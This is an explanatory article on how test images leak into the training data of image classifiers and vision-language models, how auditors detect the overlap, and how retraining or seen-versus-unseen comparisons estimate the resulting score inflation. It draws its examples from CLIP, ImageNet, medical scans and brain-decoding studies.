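# Leakage of test images into training data: removing them, retraining from scratch, and what such audits cost

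## How test images get into training data and what they do to a score

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "truck", to a photograph. Developers train a neural network to do this by showing it many labelled pictures, the training set, while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers mostly match the labels. They then run the network on another collection, the test set, and count the share of correct answers. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share, with an agreed way of scoring.

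A test score is meaningful only if the network was not trained on the test pictures. A network can label a training picture of a frog correctly because it has learned what frogs have in common, which will help it with new frogs, or because it has memorised that picture and its label, which will not. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which has happened. Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, note that all the classifiers they tested could memorise their entire training set, and that this ability grows with the size of the model. If test pictures also appear in the training data, a benchmark may partly rank models by how much they have memorised, which is a problem when the leading models differ by only a point or two.

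Leakage, which people who work on language models usually call contamination, means that information from the evaluation data reaches the model during training. Overlap is the countable part of leakage, the test items that have a copy, a near duplicate or a closely related item in the training data. A near duplicate is an image that differs from another only in cropping, size, colour, compression or a small change of view.

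Duplicates with conflicting labels help show how memorisation affects a score. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports 789 such pairs or matching-label duplicates between the training and validation sets of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures whose validation set is commonly used as a test set. For 778 of the 789 validation images, the identical training image had a different label. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 80% on the whole validation set, 29% on those 778, and 100% on the 11 whose labels agreed. Some of the 778 are presumably ambiguous pictures that are hard for any classifier to label, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

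### The routes

The simplest way for test images to leak into training data is through a random split, in which a team shuffles its pictures and sets some aside for testing. If several pictures show the same object, the shuffle spreads them across the training and test sets. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed 172 pieces or sets of household and medical waste about 24 times each. A random split put photographs of 155 of the 172 in both sets. They compared it with a source-disjoint split, in which no object (or, in other fields, no patient, photographer or hospital) appears in both sets. For two networks trained only on these photographs, the random split overstated accuracy on new objects by 15 to 19 percentage points.

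Medical scans have the same structure. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, traced a public source of brain-tumour scans to 233 patients, with about 13 image slices each. In the most widely used dataset built on it, they could match only an eighth of the test images to a patient, but 95.5% of those matched images had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Official splits can leak too. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, found 93% of the validation images from the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a satellite-image benchmark, in its training set.

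Curators sometimes check for duplicate files when they should check for duplicate images. Some security researchers classify malicious software by converting each program file into an image, one byte per pixel. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different file fingerprints but produce the same image. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that the creators of the MalNet-Tiny benchmark removed files with repeated fingerprints, but 14.9% of the test images were still pixel-identical to a training image.

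When a model is trained on one dataset and tested on another, careful splitting within each dataset does not prevent overlap between them if both drew on the same websites or places. *On Train-Test Class Overlap and Detection for Image Retrieval* (Song, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in image retrieval, the task of finding other photographs of the same object. It compared the field's most popular training set, Google Landmarks v2 clean, with its most popular test sets, which consist of 70 query photographs each from Oxford and Paris. Although different groups had collected and released these datasets, the training set contained the landmark in 38 of the Oxford queries and 36 of the Paris ones. Many other pairs of datasets drew on the photo site Flickr. In one such pair, Ramos and colleagues found about 1.5% of the test and validation images of COCO, an object-detection benchmark,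 in the training part of OpenImages. The overlap can be far larger between small datasets from one community. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images in one Vietnamese captioning dataset were near duplicates of training images in another.

Merging datasets has the same effect. In one brain-scan dataset that Vangala and colleagues audited, 82.9% of the images also appear in a larger dataset, because its maker built it partly from the smaller one. Anyone who trains a model on the larger dataset and reports "external validation" on the smaller one is mostly testing the model on its training images.

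Test images can also enter through pretraining, in which a network learns from a huge general collection before anyone has decided what it will be used for. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with text, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, where most benchmarks are also public. CLIP's developers, Radford, Kim and colleagues, report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that the largest overlap they found, 21.5%, was with a test of guessing the country where a photograph was taken. The test's makers had drawn it from a public photo collection, and a filtered part of that collection was in CLIP's training data. Pretraining data are often proprietary, as Park, Cai and colleagues point out in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (2025), so outsiders often cannot run such a check.

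A team can inherit leakage from a pretrained network even if the data it collects itself contains no test images. Few people train from scratch; most download a pretrained network and adjust it to their task with a smaller dataset. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whoever brings in a pretrained model also brings in its entire pretraining dataset. Caltech warns on its download page for CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs, that the test set may overlap with the training data of any network pretrained on ImageNet or Flickr images. In *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, the blogger guopei found 23 identical pairs.

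The effect of leaked test images on a score depends partly on whether their labels leaked too. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), which covers tests of how models cope with unfamiliar kinds of image, recommends either training from scratch or starting from a network pretrained on images without labels, because such a network probably carries less test information than one pretrained with labels.

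### How auditors search for overlap

A pixel-by-pixel comparison misses cropped or recompressed copies. Auditors therefore use a network to give each image an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images lie close together. For each test image, they find the training image with the nearest embedding and flag the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Ramos and colleagues took their embeddings from CLIP and used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. They counted a pair as identical from 0.98 and as near-identical from 0.95. The method works at scale. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large open training set for models that handle images and text, applies it to 66 public test sets. A person should then check the flagged pairs, because many can be false matches. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), checking reduced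 1,195 candidate pairs to 15 truly overlapping images out of 25,417. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), the search flagged 19.8% of one benchmark's images, but inspection showed that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle, taken of different patients.

### What overlap adds to a score

Suppose a share p of the test items has a match in the training data. These items are the seen subset, and the others are the unseen subset. Write U for the model's accuracy on the unseen items and E for its accuracy on the seen ones. The reported score is the weighted average:

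reported score = (1 − p)U + pE

Now suppose the developers had run the same training method without the leaked images. Accuracy on the items that used to be seen would have been some other number, E0. If the removal leaves the unseen items unaffected, the score would have been (1 − p)U + pE0. Inflation is the reported score minus this one. The unseen items cancel, which leaves:

inflation = p(E − E0)

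For example, a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 also appear in the training data (p = 10%). The model correctly classifies 720 of the 900 unseen images (U = 80%) and 95 of the 100 seen ones (E = 95%), so its reported score is 81.5%. Without exposure, it would have classified 88 of those 100 correctly (E0 = 88%), for a score of 80.8%. Exposure therefore raises the score by 0.7 points.

Without E0, comparing the reported 81.5% with the 80% on unseen images gives a difference of 1.5 points. This is about twice the true figure, because the seen images in this example were easier to begin with. The difference equals p(E − U), which can be higher or lower than the true figure.

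E0 can't be observed on a model that has already seen the images, so Larson and Leach approximate it. Malware comes in families of related programs, some easier to recognise than others, so they recalculated accuracy on the unseen images as if these had the same mix of families as the seen ones. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, accuracy on the seen images was still 22 points higher. With 36.2% of the test set seen, the formula gives an inflation of about 8 points. When they retrained using a random split that kept duplicates together, accuracy fell by 8.4 points. On another benchmark, MaleVis, the formula also gives 8 points, against a measured 6.1. The estimates agree reasonably well with the measurements, given that the splits differed and that removing duplicates also changed the make-up of the test set.

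The brain scans show how much a conclusion can depend on E0. In the most widely used dataset, 28.8% of the test images have a near-identical copy in the training set, yet when Vangala and colleagues dropped those images from the test, the average score of nine networks rose by 0.9 points. They conclude that memorisation does not drive the scores. Maps of the image regions the networks rely on support this, showing no real difference between seen and unseen scans. But dropping test images compares E with U. If the duplicated scans were harder than the rest, exposure could have raised their scores to the same level as the others without affecting the total. The team tried to settle this using two models that had never trained on these datasets. One scored 3.5 points higher on the duplicated scans and the other 10.1 points lower, so the question stays open. The "unseen" scans are also only partly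 unseen if most of them come from patients in the training set.

Even when E0 is unknown, one can often limit how much leakage could have inflated a score. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the inflation cannot exceed p(1 − E0). With 3% overlap (roughly what Barz and Denzler found in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs) and a method that would reach 95% on those items anyway, leakage can add at most 0.15 points. For the bird photographs, guopei confirmed 22 matches among 5,794 test images, which cannot add more than 0.4 points whatever E0 is, though a search for identical files misses near duplicates. The 100% ceiling also helps to explain why leakage in the waste photographs affected only some models. The best pretrained network that Jahan and colleagues tested scored 98.8% on objects it had never seen (by macro-averaged F1, a measure that weights all classes equally), so a random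 split could hardly raise its score, while the networks trained from scratch had plenty of room to gain.

Inflation can also be negative. This happens when E is less than E0, as may be the case for the ImageNet twins with conflicting labels.

Here, p is a share of the test set. Measuring the overlap as a share of the training set can be misleading. The landmark images that Song and colleagues removed made up 0.1% of the training data but were relevant to 74 of the 140 test queries.

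The derivation also assumed that removing leaked images does not change accuracy on the unseen items. This is reasonable when the leaked images are extra copies or a very small share of the training data. Larson and Leach trained on the same distinct pictures with and without extra copies, which made the training set up to 2.3 times as large, and accuracy on clean test pictures changed by at most 1.3 points. The assumption is less safe when cleaning removes many distinct images, because a network trained on a leaked picture of a frog also learns something about other frogs.

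Researchers have dealt with leaked test images in three ways. The first is to remove the overlapping images from the training data, retrain from scratch (from random starting weights), and compare the retrained model with the original, which measures E0 directly. The second is to keep the model and compare its accuracy on test images that were in its training data with its accuracy on those that were not. Radford and colleagues did this to avoid "an expensive re-train" for every new benchmark. The third is to leave the training data alone and replace either the whole test set or only the overlapping images with images the model was not trained on.

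## The case for removing the test images and retraining from scratch

The case for retraining rests on the need to measure E0, the accuracy a model would have on the leaked images if it had never trained on them. The direct way to measure E0 is to train such a model. Methods that avoid retraining must instead assume that seen and unseen test images are equally hard or, after a correction for class like Larson and Leach's, that the two groups differ in nothing else that matters.

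Retraining needs neither assumption, because it uses a paired design in which two models label the same pictures and differ only in their training data. The original model trains on everything, and the cleaned model trains on what remains after the overlapping images are removed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, treat the removal as an intervention, which can show what the leaked images cause, not just what they correlate with.

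### The procedure

The team first lists every image on which it will report a score. For a general-purpose model, this list is long. *DataComp* (2023), which sets up a competition in choosing training data for models like CLIP, uses 38 evaluation datasets with roughly 700,000 images in total.

The team then searches the training data for matches, usually with embeddings and a similarity threshold. The results depend heavily on which network produces the embeddings. The DataComp team tested two networks on a public collection of altered copies, with thresholds at which 90% of the flagged pairs were real copies. A network built to detect copies found 80% of them, and CLIP found 2%. Ramos and colleagues also searched with CLIP, using a threshold of 0.95, and found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies that they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed.

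Ramos and colleagues chose that threshold to avoid false matches, which makes sense for counting leaked images. Someone removing them can use a looser one, since a false match removes one training picture, while a missed copy stays in the "cleaned" data. Researchers have not agreed on a setting. Three teams using the same copy detector, SSCD, set the threshold at 0.95 (*FineVision*), 0.8 (*ViCLIP-OT*) and 0.45 (*DINOv2*, a 2023 paper on an image network from Meta that learns without labels).

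The next decision is how much to remove along with each match. The narrowest option is to remove only the matching image. The DINOv2 team discarded the whole cluster of near duplicates around it, and Song and colleagues removed all images of each matched landmark. *ViCo* (2026), on a model that writes code to reproduce charts, describes removing images by source. When the team knew which scientific paper a test chart came from, it dropped all the training figures from that paper. Retraining without the copies measures how much the model gained from training on those particular pictures, while removing whole sources or classes measures how well the method works on papers, patients or places that are new to it. The second test is harder, and it also removes more data that the model could legitimately have learned from.

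Removing training images can lower a model's score even if none of them were leaked test images. To account for this, the team can train a third model, a size-matched control, after removing the same number of randomly chosen images. If the cleaned model scores lower than the control, the difference is due to which images were removed, since both models lost the same number.

All the models need the same architecture, settings and length of training. Length needs care because a model that makes a fixed number of passes through a smaller dataset gets fewer training steps. Ideally, each model is trained with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), since two runs on identical data give slightly different scores.

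Finally, the team tests every model on the same images and reports accuracy on the leaked ones separately. The original model's accuracy on the leaked images is E, and the cleaned model's is E0. If the team removed only copies, accuracy on the other test images should barely change. If it falls, the team also removed data that helped the model with those images.

### Why training has to start from random weights

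Training the exposed model a little longer on the cleaned data would take much less computation than retraining from scratch, but nothing in the extra training makes the model forget the leaked images. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current training images, and the cleaned data contain nothing that contradicts a memorised answer about a removed image. Some of what the model memorised may fade as the weights shift, but by an unknown amount. Its accuracy on the leaked images would then probably lie between E and E0, so the measured inflation would be too small. The extra training can also change the model's score for reasons unrelated to the leak.

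The same problem arises when a team retrains only part of a model. Most models that answer questions about pictures combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings, with a language model, and many teams download both. In the earlier example, accuracy on the 100 leaked images (a tenth of the test set) was 95% after exposure and 88% without it. Suppose the downloaded encoder had also learned from the leaked images. The team cleans its own data, retrains everything except the encoder, and gets 92% on those images. It would report that the leak inflated accuracy on the whole test set by 0.3 points, when the true figure is 0.7. The encoder's exposure raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other leaves out its effect.

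*FineVision* reports an experiment on four open training sets, including its own. The team removed images that matched any of 66 public test sets, then retrained a small model on each cleaned set. Average scores on 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points. The measured drops are too small, because every run started from the same downloaded vision encoder (SigLIP2) and language model (SmolLM2), and the cleaning could not undo the effect of any test images these had already learned from.

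On the other hand, part of the drop may come from losing useful training data. The team reports no size-matched control, and its search flagged some charts that share a template with a test chart but show different numbers. The drop also did not closely follow the amount of overlap. It was 2.8 points for The Cauldron, where 3.1% of images had matches, and 3.7 points for Cambrian-7M, where 2.3% did. These percentages are shares of the training data, though, not of the test sets.

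Searching for matches with an exposed network does no such harm, because that network's weights do not enter the new model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched with one CLIP model and then trained others from scratch.

### Cleaning before training, from 2019 to 2026

Some developers remove test images before they train anything. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, did this with JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled images. They removed every duplicate and near duplicate they found of an image in any of their test sets, fewer than 50,000 images in all. They trained their largest network on the rest, then fine-tuned it for each benchmark by training it further on that benchmark's own, much smaller training set.

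They also report that the network scored 87.8% on ImageNet with the full data and 87.54% with the cleaned data. On four smaller benchmarks, the full data gave an advantage of 0.2 points or less. Since 6,470 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images had a match in JFT-300M (p = 13%), the formula gives a gain from exposure of about 2 points on the matched images. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the reported spread of 0.02 points covers only three rounds of fine-tuning. Repeating the far longer pretraining might well change the scores by more than the 0.26-point difference between the two ImageNet results.

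The effect might be small here for two reasons. An automatic process had labelled JFT-300M with the dataset's own 18,291 categories, so the test images leaked without their benchmark labels. The comparison also covers only the pretraining data, and the ImageNet training set, which the team used for fine-tuning in both cases, has near duplicates of 879 test images.

DataComp's competitors choose their training data from a shared pool, so the organisers apply the filter once for all of them. They downloaded about 16.8 billion images and flagged 2.8% of them, roughly 470 million, as near duplicates of evaluation images. They excluded these before releasing the pool of 12.8 billion. If the detector does as well on web images as it did in their test, about a fifth of the altered copies of evaluation images are still in the pool.

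Using a much looser threshold, the DINOv2 team cut its pool from 1.1 billion images to 744 million. Most of the discarded third probably resembled benchmark images rather than being copies of them. The team then used images from existing datasets as queries to collect similar pictures from the pool. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises this "benchmark-centric" selection in DINOv2 and its successor, along with the practice of adding benchmark training images and repeating them up to 100 times. These practices make the training data look more like the tests without leaking any test images, so a high score after such filtering is weaker evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

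Test images are easiest to exclude when a team knows exactly which ones it will use. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (2022), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues trained a network on captioned photographs from COCO and compared its internal activity with brain scans of eight people who had viewed photographs from the same collection. They first removed the brain study's photographs from the network's training and validation data, so the network could not have memorised them from that data.

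Developers still clean their data before training in 2025 and 2026, some more thoroughly than others. The ViCo team searched its 60,000 candidate training charts by comparing file fingerprints, then perceptual hashes (short codes that barely change when someone resizes or recompresses an image), and then CLIP embeddings with a threshold of 0.88. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, keeps most near duplicates because a reseller's copy has its own watermark and framing, but withholds the 10,955 that match a test image. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a laxer rule for the later stages of training a model that handles images and text. The team dropped a training question if its picture had a CLIP similarity above 0.98 to a picture in one of 29 benchmarks and its text was also similar. When Ramos and colleagues tested a CLIP search at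 0.98, it found only 8% of altered copies, so this rule probably removes little besides exact copies.

A team that trains only a cleaned model gets a fairer score but does not learn how much the leak would have added. That is enough for some purposes, such as comparing two datasets. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compares a model trained on data the company selected with one trained on the original, unselected data. DatologyAI cleaned both sets against all its benchmarks, so the selected data's average advantage of 11.7 points is unlikely to come from leaked images in one set. Both models also use the same downloaded encoder, SigLIP2. If the encoder was trained on test images, that probably helped both models, which affects the comparison less than the scores themselves.

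### Retraining CLIP without the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well on unusual pictures because it has trained on similar ones. Their main example was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 sketches of things that ImageNet shows mostly in photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet do badly on it. CLIP does much better, but it learned from the web, which has many sketches.

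Since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, the researchers used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with captions. They removed redundant images, which halved the collection and made repeated training practical, and then added ImageNet's training set. A model trained on these 201 million images classified 50.21% of the sketches correctly. It worked "zero-shot", picking the class name that best matched each picture without training on the benchmark.

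They could not simply remove all sketches, because nobody can say exactly where that category ends. (Does a photograph of a tattoo count?) They used ImageNet as a yardstick instead. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and noted the similarity. They then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. With s for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a training image x has to go if, for any test image t,

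s(t, x) > the largest s(t, z) among all ImageNet training images z

If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, for example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues remove every LAION picture whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6, including exact copies and other people's drawings of violins. The limit is different for each sketch. Afterwards, no test sketch has a closer match in the training data than it has in ImageNet. They call the full set of these limits the "similarity gap".

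They applied the rule separately to six test sets and trained a new CLIP model from scratch each time, which took several days per model on eight A100 GPUs. Each row of the table gives one model's result on the test set whose close matches they had removed from its training data.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, cleaned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |
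| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet validation set | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer set of the same kind) | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network got wrong) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, about a tenth of its value, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.4. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report a relative change of under 1% for the other four test sets, which matches their figures for three of them, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 0.34 points, or 1.5%. Changes of this size are probably noise. For example, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.3 points, for no obvious reason, when they removed the close matches of ImageNet-V2. The drop on sketches is too large to be noise,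 and it was again 5.4 points when they repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's training set.

They conclude that close matches help but do not explain most of CLIP's success. Judging by networks trained only on ImageNet, they would expect a model as accurate as the cleaned one on ordinary photographs to get about 14% of the sketches right, but the cleaned model got 44.8%.

#### A 34-point gap and a 5-point drop

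Mayilvahanan and colleagues also sorted the sketches by how close their nearest match in the training data was. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M got about 35% right among the sketches with no close match, and up to 69% among those with a duplicate. Removing the duplicates and millions of other close matches before retraining lowered the score by only 5 points, so the 34-point gap overstates the effect of leakage.

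The 34-point gap is between different sketches tested on one model. A drawing that many websites have copied may well be a clear, typical picture of its subject, and one that resembles nothing else on the web may be odd or badly drawn, so some of the gap could remain even if the model had trained on neither. The 5-point difference is between two models tested on the same sketches, so the difficulty of the sketches cancels out. It is also an average over the whole test set, and most of the sketches had no duplicate in the training data to remove.

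Even the 5-point drop is only partly due to copies. Only 1,553 of the sketches, or 3.1%, have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, so copies could account for at most 3.1 points, and only if the original model got all of these sketches right and the cleaned model got them all wrong. A more realistic guess, with 69% for E and 35% for E0, gives about 1 point. Most of the drop must therefore come from sketches that had no copy in the training data but did have related images there, such as other drawings of the same kind of object. Whether to call that leakage depends on what the benchmark is for. Learning from other sketches is fine if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model recognises new sketches, but the related drawings matter as much as the copies if it is meant to measure how a model copes with a style it has hardly met.

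The experiment has no size-matched control. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained some models after removing images at random, but they removed 50 million or more and did not train these models for the comparison in the table. Still, losing 4% of the data is unlikely to explain the drop. The model that lost 5.4 points on sketches lost only 0.3 on the ImageNet validation set and did slightly better than the original on ObjectNet. In another run, they removed the half of the LAION images least similar to the sketches, and accuracy on sketches rose from 48.6% to 50.2%.

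A random control would also leave open whether the model suffered from losing those particular pictures or from having fewer sketches in general. A better control may have been to remove 8.3 million of the 8.9 million LAION images just below the limit, instead of the closest matches. That would have come closer to showing how much a general shortage of similar pictures hurts the model. The cleaned model still had all 8.9 million of these images, which were nearly as close as the ones it lost, and this helps explain why it did so well.

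### Tests that come after the training

A team can remove only the test images it knows about. Kolesnikov and colleagues note that developers often do not know in advance what others will use a pretrained model for. Someone may compile a new benchmark next year from photographs already on the web, and a model trained without today's test images may still have trained on many of those photographs. Most groups cannot retrain a large model for each new benchmark.

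Removing test images from the training data can also leave too little to train on. The ViCLIP-OT team had so few Vietnamese captions that it kept its training set whole and removed the matching images from the test sets instead. This left only 157 images in the worst-affected test set, so the team added that dataset's remaining training images to have enough to test on.

The usual answer to the first problem is that nobody needs a model that is clean for every possible test. Researchers can rerun the exclusion for the benchmarks that matter, as they have done for landmark retrieval and for guessing where a photograph was taken. One run can also serve several benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a model after removing the close matches of all six test sets, 12.4 million images in total. It scored 44.1% on sketches and 67.9% on ImageNet-R, somewhat lower than the models they had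 cleaned for each of those sets alone, because pictures that resemble one set often resemble the other. A combined run gives a clean score for every benchmark it covers, but it does not isolate the effect of each benchmark's own matches.

Open data make such reruns easier. The FineVision team released its training set without removing the flagged images, reasoning that a match does not prove a leak. But it published its search tool and the embeddings of the 66 test sets, so anyone can remove the matches for the benchmarks they care about. If a model is proprietary, only its developer can remove the matches and retrain. Outsiders can at best train a smaller model on similar public data. Because larger models can memorise more, as Barz and Denzler note, the smaller model's scores may be less inflated than the original's.

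## The case for keeping the model and comparing seen with unseen test images

Once a team knows which test images were in the training data, it can estimate the effect of the leak without training another model. It has usually run the model on the whole test set already, so it only has to score the stored answers separately for the seen and unseen images. The result applies to the model that people use. When someone publishes a new benchmark, the team can repeat the search and the scoring, and so can outsiders if the developer has published a list of the training images. The team can also split the test images by source, for example by comparing pictures by photographers whose other work was in the training data with pictures by photographers whose work was not.

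Audits of this kind often find that few images overlap and that dropping them barely changes the score. If that is the usual result, retraining a large model would mostly correct the score by a tenth of a point.

### CLIP's overlap analysis

The best-known example is OpenAI's analysis of CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Radford and colleagues accept that removing every duplicate before training guarantees a clean score. But adding a benchmark later would have meant retraining the model or reporting a score that leakage might have raised by an unknown amount. One training run processed 12.8 billion images (32 passes through 400 million), so they measured the overlap instead.

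The team first looked for copies with CLIP's own embeddings, which are similar when people would describe two images alike. Pictures of two different soccer balls, or of two flowers of the same species, had almost identical embeddings. But two copies of one furry or striped picture could have surprisingly different embeddings if different software had resized them. The team therefore trained a separate detector on about 30 million of the training images. A program cropped, stretched, resized, slightly rotated, compressed or recoloured each image, and the detector learned to give the original and the altered version similar embeddings and all other images different ones.

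The team ran this detector on 35 test datasets, inspected the closest matches by eye, and set a threshold for each dataset so that nearly all flagged pairs were genuine. They called the test images above the threshold Overlap, the rest Clean, and the whole test set All. They measured the accuracy of their largest ResNet model on each set and reported its accuracy on All minus its accuracy on Clean as the inflation. This difference equals p(E − U), where p is the share of test images that were seen, and E and U are the accuracies on seen and unseen images.

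A few lucky answers could produce such a gap, so the team also ran a significance test. Suppose Overlap contains n images and the model gets k of them right. If the model did no better on these images than on the others, each answer would be like a toss of a coin that comes up "correct" with probability U, the accuracy on Clean. The test computes

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n tosses and probability U

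A very small value means that luck alone is unlikely to explain so many correct answers.

Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected overlap. Some consist of images that people rarely post on the web, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, and two contain images newer than CLIP's training data. Across all 35, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts were still significant after a Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for running many tests at once.

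The largest shift in accuracy was 0.6 points, on the bird benchmark Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. Dividing the shift by the overlap gives a gap of about 5 points between seen and unseen images. Birdsnap has 2,149 test photographs, so the gap amounts to about 13 extra correct answers on some 260 seen photographs. Country211, the geography test, had 21.5% overlap but shifted by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues read the captions of the duplicates and found that they often did not mention where the photograph was taken, so many of the leaked images came without the answer.

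The significance test is weak when few images overlap. In a test set of 2,000 images with 2.2% overlap, Overlap contains 44 images. If the model scores 70% on Clean, it would have to get 40 of those 44 right (91%) for the gap to be significant under the corrected test, so the test could miss a gap of nearly 20 points. But a 20-point gap on 2.2% of the images adds only 0.4 points to the total score. The test is therefore poor evidence about how much the model memorised, although the small overlap limits how far memorisation can have raised the total.

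That limit holds only if the detector found most of the copies, which the team could not check across 400 million images. Missed copies stay in Clean and can raise its accuracy. If the detector finds only half of the copies, All minus Clean is about half its true size. False matches distort the result less. They shrink the gap between Overlap and Clean but also enlarge p, so the product stays about the same if the falsely matched images are as hard as the rest.

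### The same comparison in 2026

Researchers still use much the same method. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that matches photographs with detailed captions. They deleted the 15 of their 25,417 test images that were also in the training data, along with the captions, then rescored their own model and two rivals. The score was the share of queries for which a model ranked the right match first. Each model's average score over three test sets and both directions (finding the caption for an image, and the image for a caption) changed by at most 0.02 points. The largest change in any single score was 0.08 points. Their own model's average rose from 86.89% to 86.91%.

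The overlap is so small that the difficulty of the images hardly matters. Even in the test set with the highest share of overlapping images, only 2 of 1,000 queries in each direction had a leaked image as their answer, so learning those answers could have added at most 0.2 points.

Developers of language models divide test questions in a similar way, but a training document may contain only part of a question, so overlap becomes a matter of degree. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, searched the training data of two small language models for runs of 13 or 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in a test question. They called a question Clean if less than 20% of its tokens belonged to such runs, and Dirty if at least 80% did. They also formed the complements of these two sets, Not Clean and Not Dirty. For each of the four sets they computed

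Z = (score on the set − score on all questions) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is that of the score on a random set of the same size. They counted leakage as significant only if Z was above 2 or below −2 for all four sets.

Only the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP met this condition, and only for the larger model and the 13-token runs. That model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 Clean questions, 85.5 on the 2,960 Dirty ones, and 82.3 overall. The overall score was 1.2 points above the Clean score, twice the largest shift in CLIP's analysis. The gap per question was smaller than on Birdsnap, but 38% of the questions fell outside Clean.

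The expense of retraining is a much weaker reason to keep the model here than it was for CLIP. Wang and colleagues trained the larger model in 46 hours for about $1,472. For a similar sum, they could have removed the matching text, retrained the model and measured E0 directly.

### Brain-decoding research

In some fields, test images overlap with training data because both come from the same source. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people viewed thousands of photographs from COCO in a brain scanner, and COCO is also a common source of training data for image models. Many studies use such a model to work out from the scans what a person was looking at. If the model has already trained on the test photographs, a good result may come partly from memorization instead of the brain signal.

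An early check on a different brain dataset only counted the overlap. Agrawal, Stansbury and colleagues (*Pixels to Voxels*, 2014) used a network trained on ImageNet to predict the brain activity of two people who had viewed 1,386 photographs. They found five of these photographs in ImageNet and concluded that there was no substantial overlap. They were probably right, but they tested their predictions on only 126 of the photographs and did not report how many of the five were among them. If all five were, the overlap was 4% of the test set, compared with 0.4% of all the photographs.

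Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, also compared scores. They had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to reconstruct what a person saw. After publishing their first results, they noticed that about 7% of their test images were in LAION-5B, the web collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained. They measured how often a reconstruction resembled the true photograph more than it resembled another one, where guessing would give 50%. The score was 74.3% both with and without the overlapping images. Allowing for rounding, scores for seen and unseen images differed by at most about 1.4 points.

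They also tried a newer version of Stable Diffusion with a different text encoder, because they understood that the original encoder had been trained on COCO. Accuracy was 74.5%, again almost unchanged. This second check is weaker evidence, since the new encoder was trained on LAION-5B, the dataset in which they had found the overlapping images.

In October 2026, another team found that its models did worse on the test images seen in training. *MindVLM* (Yin, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes a system that captions a photograph someone viewed in the scanner. The system uses the person's brain activity to select parts of the photograph, and LLaVA-v1.5, an existing model that handles images and text, describes those parts. LLaVA's developers published a list of the images they used for instruction tuning, a late stage of training on examples of requests and good answers. Yin and colleagues matched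 this list to the brain dataset by COCO identification numbers, without a similarity search, and found that LLaVA had trained on 232 of their 1,000 test photographs.

They compared results on seen and unseen photographs for MindVLM and for LLaVA alone, given the whole picture. Both measures in the table compare a model's caption with captions people wrote. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words, and BLEU-4 is based on identical runs of four words.

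| Measure | Model | Seen | Unseen | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | LLaVA | 49.3 | 64.2 | −14.9 (−23.2 to −6.2) |
| CIDEr | MindVLM | 38.8 | 59.7 | −20.8 (−27.5 to −13.9) |
| BLEU-4 | LLaVA | 11.7 | 13.2 | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.2) |
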